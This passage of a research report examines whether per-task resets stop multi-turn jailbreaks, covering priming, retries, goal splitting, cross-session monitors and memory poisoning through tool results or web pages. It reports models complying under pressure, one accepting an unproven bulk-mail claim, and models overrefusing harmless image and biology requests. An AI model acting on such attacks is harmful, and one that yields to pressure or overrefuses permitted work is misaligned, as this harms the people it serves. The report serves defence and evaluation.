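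Keeping the last two scenes produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, so removing more text doesn't always make a partial reset more effective. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes noise without its beginning.

The researchers also measured Llama 3 8B's activations along a direction that earlier work had found to be closely tied to refusing. Suppressing this direction stops a model from refusing. In the final layer, the value along it was 2.35 for the original harmful request. Under STAR, it fell to 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third.

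About 94% of that fall came in the first turn, before much history could build up. The persona and the milder wording probably account for most of it, and an attacker can use both again at the start of the next task, even after a reset. Yet removing the history weakened the attack more than removing either the persona or the milder wording, so this one reading can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also caution that harmless technical discussions and creative writing produce low readings.

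### Earlier refusals

A transcript can contain refusals as well as concessions, and the refusals can make later compliance less likely. When Li and colleagues inserted a refusal into the history, the model complied less often with the same final request. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening scene. STAR edits refusals out for this reason. Without retries, refusals stayed in the history and success fell by 19.7%, although losing the extra attempts must account for some of that drop.

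Refusals can also persist where they serve no purpose. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested the ChatGPT website, then running GPT-5.1, in November 2025. In each of 30 chats, DeVilling first asked it to remove the watermark text from a copyrighted photo, which it refused, and then asked for four unrelated images, such as a coffee cup on a table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests, compared with none of 40 in ten control chats without the photo. It still wrote a Python function when asked, so the effect was limited to images, and only a new chat cleared it. The cause may have been a filter around the model, and the test covered only one product on one day.

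A reset would have helped those users, but it would also erase a refusal that had been protecting the system. Attackers can gain from discarding an unsuccessful conversation, as Wei and colleagues found when they gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns. Continuing from the full transcript raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. Starting a new conversation and replaying only the few queries needed to reach the most promising point of the old one raised it by 17.4 points. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the final rates were 22.0% and 33.9%. Some of the advantage may come from the extra replays needed to find those queries.

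A refusal may not protect the model for long. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused a harmful request became substantially more likely to comply as a simulated hostile user continued the conversation, starting around the third or fourth turn. Whether a reset helps or hurts therefore depends partly on what the transcript contains at that point.

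### Deleting text and asking a model to ignore it

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, comes closer to testing an actual reset, though with false answers instead of harmful requests. In each conversation, a user insisted with growing force that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. Shnaidman then tried various ways of undoing the pressure and measured what remained as

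Δ = p(wrong answer after the repair) − p(wrong answer in a clean context)

In one test, for example, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answers an average probability of 0.09 in a clean context and 0.92 after the pressure. When the user asked it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge, the probability fell only to 0.75, a Δ of 0.66 from the clean context.

Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A repair counted as successful if it brought Δ to within 0.025 of zero and met four other conditions, including one on accuracy.

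| Repair | Combinations restored (of 14) |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warns about the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstructed statement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Software removes the pressure turns | 14 |
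| Software starts a fresh context | 14 |

The design almost guarantees the two perfect scores, because once the pressure is gone, the model reads nearly the same text as in the clean control. The scores confirm the earlier arithmetic, in which a complete reset returns a model to its original probabilities. The more useful finding is that the verbal repairs performed badly, so a product that resets by adding an instruction to disregard everything above has not removed the priming.

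Deleting only some of the pressure turns also worked poorly. In five combinations where the pressure had a strong lasting effect, the average Δ was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the most forceful turn and 0.28 with only the mildest turn left. Δ reached zero only when all the pressure turns were deleted.

These were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the pressure was blunt and repetitive. A larger model might follow an instruction to ignore earlier text more reliably. Qwen2.5 7B did so on one of the two question sets, where its Δ after an ordinary reset request was only 0.01. But developers can't assume a verbal reset works unless they have tested it on their own model.

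### How much history an attack needs

The value of a reset also depends on how many of its earlier turns an attack needs in order to work. Wei and colleagues measured this by taking the last *k* queries of an attack and sending them, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote fresh replies. They define the effective horizon as the smallest *k* that recovers the original score:

H_eff = min{k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

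where v is the original score, ṽₖ is the score from replaying the last *k* queries and ε is the loss they allow. If an attack took five turns and its last two queries are enough, its effective horizon is 2.

Among 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the effective horizon (the number of queries sufficient for success) averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three queries. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their final query. The effective horizon may be underestimated, since replies vary from run to run and a single lucky replay can make a short sequence appear sufficient. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest repeating the replays.

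An attacker may have needed the early turns to find the later queries. But once the attacker has those queries, a reset between the second and third turns of a five-turn attack may remove nothing the attack still needs. A reset would help more against an attacker who is still searching for queries and whose next message depends on the target's earlier replies.

### A trial nobody seems to have published

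As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of per-task resets against priming attacks. STAR removes history within an attack, and Shnaidman studies false answers. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compares one conversation with several fresh ones, but its attackers split a harmful goal into innocent-looking parts, and these attackers did better with fresh conversations.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents doing ordinary work, is a good template for the missing trial. It gave agents the same tasks in two ways, either with a fresh session for each task or with up to 40 tasks in a row in one persistent session. The grading was also identical, so any difference had to come from the persistent session or from chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had nearly the same average success rate both ways, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's was 5.9 percentage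 points lower in persistent sessions.

Some carry-over did not show up in the averages. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4's average success rate fell by only 0.2 points in persistent sessions, but the share of tasks it solved in all three of its runs fell by 7.6 points. Files can also carry errors from one task to the next. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. A safety trial should therefore repeat each test several times and keep all the state that a real deployment would keep.

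### A test of carry-over

Such a trial needs two tasks. The first tries to prime the assistant, and the second, the probe, asks for something the assistant ought to refuse. With the expense assistant, the priming task could be a batch of small claims with plausible excuses, and the probe could be a $610 dinner with no receipt. An approval counts as a success for the attacker. The researcher runs the pair in three arms:

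| Arm | First task | State between tasks | Invented result on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Priming | Kept | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Reset | Priming | Cleared | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Harmless | Ordinary claims of similar length | Kept | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The wording of the probe, the model, its settings and the judge must be the same in every arm. Running the arms in random order prevents an unannounced model update from affecting only one of them.

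Carry-over is then the difference in success on the probe:

carry-over = p(shared) − p(reset) = 30% − 7% = 23 percentage points

The harmless arm separates the effect of the priming from the effect of having any history. Here the priming text accounts for 20 of the 23 points, and a long but harmless history accounts for the other three. Without this arm, a researcher could mistake the general effects of a longer context for a successful attack.

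If the reset is complete, the 7% in the reset arm is the probe's success rate by itself. If the reset misses something, such as a saved note, that 7% includes some carry-over and the 23 points are an underestimate. A fourth arm, with a harmless first task followed by a reset, would check this. If the reset is complete, the first task makes no difference, so both reset arms should have the same success rate.

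### How certain the result is

If the arms are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With rates of 30% and 7% from 200 trials each, the standard error of the difference is 0.037 and the interval runs from about 16 to 30 points, which is clear evidence of carry-over. The interval for the three-point difference between the harmless and reset arms runs from about −3 to 9 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

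Using the same 200 probes in both arms allows a paired comparison, which is usually a little more precise. If 10 probes succeed in both arms, 50 only with shared state and 4 only after a reset, the totals are still 60 and 14, but the interval narrows to about 17 to 29 points.

Repeated trials of one probe are less informative than trials of different probes. If the 200 trials in each arm are really 20 probes run ten times each, and results for the same probe have a correlation of 0.3, each arm provides only as much information as about 54 independent trials. The interval then widens to roughly 9 to 37 points. Froger and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole sequences of tasks when they calculate their intervals, instead of treating every task as separate evidence. DeVilling's control group has the same problem, because its 40 requests came from only ten chats. Its zero refusals are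 compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 8.8% if each request is counted as an independent trial, but up to about 31% if each chat is.

A result of zero also needs an interval. If an attack never succeeds in 200 independent trials after a reset, the highest success rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the solution to

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant that handled 10,000 such probes would fail on about 150 of them. Showing that a reset leaves almost no carry-over takes a larger trial than showing that carry-over exists. With success rates near 7% in both reset arms, it takes about 1,250 trials per arm to narrow the interval to two points on either side.

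Researchers often omit such calculations. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Judge error

The expense example has an easy judge, because a few lines of code can check whether the assistant approved the claim. Tests that use harmful requests generally need a person or a model to read the replies, and mistakes then affect the measured carry-over. If a judge correctly identifies a share *s* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

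measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both arms. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 10%, a true difference of 23 points appears as about 18. A very permissive judge can hide most of the benefit of a reset by counting failures as successes in both arms.

Judges can disagree widely, as the comparison by Zhang and colleagues showed, so a researcher should estimate *s* and *f* by having people label a random sample of replies from each arm.

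A judge that treats the arms differently is a more serious problem. If it sees the priming conversation, it might become suspicious of a harmless answer or be primed itself. The simplest precaution is to hide which arm a reply came from. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, removed the intervention prompts, system messages and reasoning from 27 matched conversations before two models scored them. In a test of resets, the judge should see only the probe and the reply. The probe therefore needs a reply that makes sense without the history, since an answer such as "Yes, do the same again" would be ambiguous.

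### Attackers who know about the reset

Keeping the probe fixed is the right way to measure carry-over, but it doesn't show how well a reset protects against an attacker who knows about the reset. That attacker could move the priming text into the probe task. A second experiment should therefore let the attacker design separate attacks for the assistant with shared state and the assistant with resets, using the same number of messages and attempts for each. Suppose the best attack succeeds 30% of the time with shared state and 25% with resets. The reset would then have removed 23 points of carry-over in the fixed-probe test but lowered this attacker's success rate by only five points.

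A large carry-over shows that priming passes between tasks and that the reset stops it. The adaptive test shows whether attackers can get the same result another way. A company that reports only the carry-over could give customers far too much confidence in the reset.

A trial report should list exactly what the reset cleared, including memory, files and permissions, and state the number of attempts per goal and how technical failures were handled. Froger and colleagues reran tasks after crashes so that one failed attempt wouldn't disrupt all the later tasks in a session.

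It should also state whether the researchers restored every kind of state between trials in every arm. If a note from a shared-state trial carries over into the next reset trial, the reset will look less effective than it is, while a refusal that carries over may make it look more effective.

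## What can an attacker still do when every task starts fresh?

Even if no history, memory, files or permissions pass from one task to the next, an attacker can still prime the model within a single task, repeat a failed attack until it works, or divide a harmful goal among tasks that each look innocent. The last two work because the attacker can remember the results of earlier tasks and use them in later ones.

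### Priming inside one task

A reset does nothing until the task ends, and most of the attacks described so far fit easily into one task. STAR needed at most seven turns, and attackers can condense a whole conversation into a single message.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on filters for dangerous requests, describes another way to fit an attack into one context. The attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material, such as a large body of code, and has the model reassemble them. A filter that checks only the incoming text may miss the attack.

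This method can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this type, which also disguised the output, on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Because the two drops differed so much, they expect that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

### Repeated attempts

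The earlier formula for repeated attempts follows from the chance that they all fail. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the expense assistant, starting fresh, has a 5% chance of approving claim 15, the $610 dinner. If an employee submits it 20 times, the chance that every submission is rejected is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one approval is about 64%.

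| Chance of success per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the risk over 20 attempts down to 1%, the company would have to reduce *p* to about 0.0005, a hundredth of its original value. Attackers do exploit repeated attempts. Anthropic describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one gets through. Even if each variation had only a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 would succeed about 92% of the time.

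The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A perfect reset helps make this true, since every attempt starts with the model in the same state. But a researcher usually knows only the average success rate over many different requests. Suppose the average is 5% because one request in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. Twenty attempts at each would then succeed on about 10% of requests, not the 64% the formula predicts. Response Attack's three attempts fell short of the formula's prediction in the same way.

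A filter that blocks a message today will probably block the same message tomorrow, so filters can also make attempts fail together. But an attacker who learns from each failure can beat the formula's estimate, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next.

A reset also removes earlier refusals, which Li and colleagues found can make a model less likely to comply. In an invented example where the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and each refusal halves the chance for the next, an attacker would have less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. With a reset after each refusal, the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts would be 64%. But models that refuse at first sometimes give in under continued pressure, so resets could help a real attacker much less than this, or even hinder them.

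A per-task reset also clears the history for the attacker. In most chat products this gives the attacker little help, since users can already start a new conversation whenever they like. It matters more when the attacker could not otherwise clear the history. For example, an employee whose claims go into a clerk's conversation can't start a new one, but a per-task reset effectively does so after every claim.

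### An attack built on fresh sessions

In *Transient Turn Injection*, Rayhan and Jahan (2026) tested an attack that doesn't rely on the target's memory. A second model writes the prompts and uses the target's replies to improve them, but each prompt goes to the target in a new session. If a safety filter ends a session, the attacker opens another, and the earlier attempt doesn't make the new one more likely to be blocked.

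The study tested the fresh-session attack on 13 models with 50 starting prompts, allowing nine further prompts for each. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 40% for two Gemini models. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The attack did better against every model than PAIR, an established method that refines its prompts using the conversation history. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, the fresh-session attack scored 34 and PAIR scored 4.

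That comparison can't show that fresh sessions caused the difference, because the two methods also write their prompts differently. The prompts were also less innocent than the attack's description suggests. Rayhan and Jahan's classifier marked between 40% and 64% of them as unsafe, depending on the target, so a filter that reads one prompt at a time could have caught many of them. The study does show that an attack can adapt over many turns even when the model starts fresh each time.

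### A harmful goal divided among tasks

An employee who can't get a $610 dinner approved without a receipt could submit it as 16 meals of about $38. Each claim is under the $40 limit, so an assistant that sees one claim at a time is right to approve every one. Nobody has primed the assistant, and the claims break the rule only when added together.

The same approach can work with harmful requests. Isak and Dressman split two goals, making a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into parts that looked harmless. They gave the parts to nine models in one message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. An attempt counted as a success if the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% in one message, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% in separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts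 were in separate sessions, which suggests the models had been responding to the overall pattern when they could see it.

For this type of attack, starting fresh raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points over a single conversation. However, splitting the goal made no meaningful difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and two goals are too few to estimate how often it would help elsewhere. The attacker also carried useful output from one session to the next, which a reset cannot prevent because the output is already on the attacker's computer.

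Real attackers also divide their work. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files that attackers left behind when using tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around safeguards. One toolkit, Hephaestus, used more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 sets of instructions, which were written in neutral language. No agent had the full objective. Talos found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models resisted.

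These logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them, and Talos gives no overall success rate, so we can't tell from them how often models refuse such work. They are still useful as evidence of what attackers do outside a laboratory. Most of these attackers needed nothing sophisticated, and it was often enough to claim that they owned the target or were taking part in a bug-bounty programme.

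### Records the model never reads

Isolation keeps earlier tasks out of the model's context, but detecting attacks that are repeated or split across tasks requires a record of those tasks. Software can do both by logging every task under the account that submitted it and looking for patterns across the log, without ever putting any of the log into a prompt.

For the expense assistant, this could be a short program that counts how often an employee submits the same dinner and adds up each employee's meals for the day. It would detect the 20 submissions of claim 15 and the 16 small meals. The assistant would still see one claim at a time, so a lenient decision on Monday could not influence one on Tuesday.

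OpenAI's developer platform already separates application state, which its features store to carry out a request, from abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI uses to enforce its policies. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days by default. A developer could clear all the application state between tasks without affecting the logs.

Even a separate log lets earlier tasks affect later ones, because the monitor might suspend an account or send the account's next claim to a person. The isolation property then holds only for tasks that the monitor allows to run. It helps to limit the monitor to a few actions, such as allowing a task, delaying it or referring it to a person. If the monitor could write warnings into the assistant's prompt, an attacker might use them to carry text between tasks.

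Isak and Dressman tested how much such records help. Their detector, Magnet, checks the model's output in each session against a list of harmful capabilities that experts have written in advance. It stores a 1 for each capability the session produced and a 0 for the rest, then combines all of an account's sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₖ

If one session produces a convincing login page and another produces code for sending email, V contains both. Magnet flags the account once V covers a preset fraction of a known attack's components. Repeating a session or adding harmless ones doesn't remove anything from V.

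In tests on 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. A third detector, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole account and judged them together, caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's method. Isak and Dressman assumed an attacker who stays on one account. Someone who spreads the work over several accounts would leave an incomplete V on each, and defenders would need to link the accounts by payment details, devices or network addresses. The expert list also can't cover an attack that nobody has thought of.

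### False alarms and privacy

Because misuse is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Magnet's published scores imply that it flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless cases in its test. If one account in 10,000 were misused, a monitor with that error rate would flag about 350 innocent accounts for each misused one, and would miss the misused one a quarter of the time. Some of the harmless cases in the test were failed attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be lower. But V only grows, so over a few years a security teacher could collect many of the same components as a criminal. The monitor should probably let old entries expire, though that would help a patient attacker.

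The records also weaken the privacy people may expect from a fresh start. A user who sees an empty chat could reasonably think the previous one is gone, but a copy remains in a log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model. Analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found the 30-day retention hard to accept.

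Anthropic addresses this by letting these customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says it is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system in August. The system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but the two companies' plans for business customers have since become quite similar.

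Both systems reduce the loss of privacy by limiting which people can read the records, but they don't eliminate it, because software still has to read them. Alerting the customer works well if an employee or a thief with stolen credentials is responsible, but badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can use the limited signal it receives to decide whether to act against an account. Neither announcement gives detection or false-alarm rates, so it isn't yet possible to judge how much protection customers get in return for the lost privacy.

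### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Account records help with attacks that cross task boundaries. For priming inside a task, a detector can read the conversation as it develops. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a defence of this kind that needs no retraining of the model. One module rates the newest user message from 1 to 5. Another reads the history for signs of escalation, and a third judges whether the model's last reply could help someone do harm. The software combines their results into a risk score:

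F = R + Λ(R) × Ω, where Λ(R) = 1 − (R − 1)/4

R is the rating of the newest message, and Ω combines the two verdicts from the previous turn and is zero if neither found a problem. A score of up to 2 gets a normal answer, a score above 3.5 gets a refusal, and anything in between gets a restricted answer. If Ω is 2 after a suspicious turn, a message rated 3 scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the model refuses. After a harmless turn, the same message would score 3 and get a restricted answer. For a message rated 5, Λ is zero and the history makes no difference, because the rating alone is enough for a refusal. The software adds a penalty if the score keeps rising, and after one refusal it refuses everything else in the conversation.

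The researchers compared THRD with two defences, PROACT and SAGE, that judge each message separately. The table shows how often X-Teaming succeeded on HarmBench and how often each model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Attack success, Llama 3 8B (%) | Harmless questions refused, Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Harmless questions refused, Llama 3 8B (%) |
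|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 86.7 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| PROACT | 63.5 | 47.4 | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| SAGE | 86.2 | 17.5 | 61.2 | 99.6 |
| THRD | 4.0 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 18.8 |

Across two sets of harmful requests and two multi-turn attacks, THRD kept attack success rates between 0.2% and 4.0%. Removing the module that reads the conversation history raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 26.1%. THRD's first refusal came at the opening turn in only 18% of attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama, and most often came at the second turn.

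These are small models, and the attacks were not designed to defeat THRD. Ma and colleagues warn that attackers could optimise against its prompts or spread their intent over much longer conversations. THRD is also slow. On a single consumer graphics card, it adds about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama, mostly to analyse the conversation history.

The test of harmless questions used single messages, so it missed the main drawback of refusing everything after the first alarm. By the same formula that applies to an attacker's repeated attempts, if each harmless message had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, an honest user would have a 39% chance of triggering one within 50 messages and having every later message refused. A per-task reset limits this damage by letting the user start again, but it also lets an attacker do so. Allowing the conversation to continue after a refusal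 raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 5.2%.

### When more context makes detection worse

Reading more of the conversation doesn't always help. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called GradSafe. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which is the direction the model's weights would have to move to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe measures how closely each new gradient matches a reference direction. Sheta and colleagues applied it to windows of one or more user messages and took the highest score in the conversation.

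They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With windows of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were artificial and 0.76 when they came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so a detector tuned on the artificial data would be unusable in practice.

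On the real conversations, single messages gave the best AUC, 0.81, and reading the full history reduced it to 0.74. Sheta and colleagues think harmless text dilutes the signal. But on Qwen2.5 7B the order reversed, and the full history did best with a poor AUC of 0.59, so dilution can't be a general rule.

GradSafe did no better than chance at detecting 149 successful Crescendo attacks. Its AUC was 0.50 on single messages and 0.31 on three-message windows, where it rated the attacks as more innocent than ordinary conversations. GradSafe read only the user's messages in this test, which may explain the failure, since the harmful content in Crescendo tends to appear in the model's replies. THRD's results fit this explanation, because removing the module that checks replies raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama to 17.1%. A detector for gradual attacks should therefore read both sides of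 the conversation.

Monitors can also detect an attack too late to stop it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. The monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished divided attacks from harmless work well, with an AUC of 0.95. But every monitor did poorly on divided attacks under a stricter measure, which requires the warning to come between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data away at message 68. A warning at message 71 would count as a detection under the usual measure, even though the data has already been sent.

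The same thing happens in one of the Talos logs. A model helped someone build tools for flooding websites with traffic and objected more and more strongly as the real purpose became clear, but by then it had supplied the basic tools.

### The laboratories' classifiers

Anthropic's current classifier, from Cunningham and colleagues, also reads each part of the reply in the context of the full conversation. An earlier version checked the user's input and the model's output separately, which allowed attackers to disguise an answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the old one. That is about half the rate, but with only two cases the difference could easily be chance.

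The final system works in two stages to save money. A small probe screens every exchange by reading the protected model's activations, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. This costs about a fortieth as much as running the full classifier on everything. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the original system. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Those questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't carry over to fraud or hacking. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find such a method for an intermediate version without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

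A low overall rate of false alarms can also hide a high rate in one field. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It chose this because it considered the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon too great. A classifier retrained in August reduced these diversions by about 85% but still blocked professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

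### Training, length limits and permission checks

Safety training on multi-turn conversations can make a model harder to prime. The fine-tuning tested against Response Attack is one example, though it worked less well against a different attack. A newer model doesn't always do better. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests, and that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Activation capping is another defence that can act during a task.

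A limit on task length restricts how much priming an attacker can fit into a task. It would have to be very strict, since many five-turn attacks need only two or three of their queries, and cover message length as well as turns. Limiting the number of tasks per account is often more practical. Reducing the number of times an employee can submit claim 15 from 20 to five would cut the chance of an approval from 64% to 23%, and few honest employees need to submit the same dinner claim more than five times.

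Permission checks don't depend on whether the model accepts an attacker's claims. In another case from the Talos logs, a model objected that a bulk-mail campaign was close to phishing. The operator then said the addresses belonged to former users of the site, and the model withdrew its objection without any proof. That claim would not have affected a program that required proof of consent before sending. Similarly, a security-testing agent could refuse to scan any network address that isn't on a list the owner has approved.

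Such a check sets *p* to zero for the action it blocks, so the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is also zero however many times they try. The expense procedure already has one, which stops any meal over $40 without a receipt. But it would allow all 16 of the $38 meals, because each is under $40. And when the harm is in the text of an answer, such as instructions for a weapon, there may be no action to block, so the defender has to rely on training and classifiers that will sometimes fail.

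## What gets through when tasks share memory?

When tasks share memory, the assistant's own software can carry information between them for an attacker, and it may deliver the attacker's text to a task the attacker never sees. If the tasks were fully isolated, the attacker would have to carry that information from one to the next.

### Retrieve, act, write

An agent with shared memory works in a cycle. Before each task, software searches the memory for relevant entries and adds them to the context. The agent does the task, and the software then updates the memory from a record of what happened. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, write the retrieval and update steps as

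cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request in task *t*, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous task, ρ is the search method and cₜ is the text it returns. The record τₜ contains the request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer. U is whatever the memory system does with that record, such as extracting facts or merging it with older notes.

The agent reads cₜ, which depends on Mₜ₋₁, which depends on the records of all earlier tasks. Hostile text from the first task can therefore reach the fifteenth, even if every conversation starts empty. The isolation property fails whenever the retrieved text differs from what a clean memory would have supplied and the difference affects the output.

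A saved note that Leeds doesn't need receipts could reach claim 15 this way. The fresh start may make the priming more convincing, because an employee's excuse now looks like something the company told the assistant.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) gives a similar example. An agent imports a note with an instruction to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and keeps this as a default rule. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The user still gets the summary they asked for, so they could easily miss the change.

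Memory can also make a temporary instruction permanent. In a *MemSecBench* (2026) example about approving new vendors, the agent stores an instruction without its time limit and later applies it as a standing rule. Every combination of model and agent software in that benchmark was susceptible to memory attacks.

### From database access to ordinary text

Early research on memory poisoning assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. According to Xie and colleagues, the 2024 attack AgentPoison required the attacker to modify the agent's knowledge base directly. A later attack called MINJA needed only ordinary queries to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that attackers who need access to the agent would also need the user's credentials. More recent attacks, such as Zombie Agents, avoid this problem by putting malicious instructions on a web page, which the agent finds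 during its normal work and stores in its own memory.

Xie and colleagues compare this to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing malicious code, the site saves it, and the code runs in the browsers of later visitors, even if the attacker has left. With an agent, even a paraphrase of the stored text can have the same effect.

Better memory can make an agent easier to attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four routes by which text enters an agent's memory and six classes of attack that use them. Agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were more exploitable. The same design presumably makes an agent better at remembering what its user wants.

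### One poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo comes close to a direct test of what gets through shared memory, because every task starts with a fresh context and the software adds only text retrieved from memory. It contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, built from the AgentDojo benchmark and covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. In each run, the researchers append hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and then let the agent continue without interfering again.

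The text is meant to give the agent a lasting habit, such as sending $10 to a particular bank account, emailing a fixed message to a particular address or recommending a certain hotel. An agent would almost never make that transfer or send that email by chance, so either action is good evidence of carry-over even without a harmless comparison run. Calendars, accounts and other application data also carry over between tasks. But the researchers don't alter any later tool results, so the text can return only through memory unless the agent has copied it elsewhere.

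The study compares five memory systems:

- A-MEM saves a note about each session and links it to related notes.
- Graphiti builds a network of people, things and the relations between them.
- Letta keeps a small core memory that it includes in every context, along with searchable archives.
- Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session.
- Memora stores facts with links to fuller records of the sessions they came from.

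The first results are for sequences within a single domain, such as banking. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and text they had not optimised. All figures are percentages.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals the agent acted on | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
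| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
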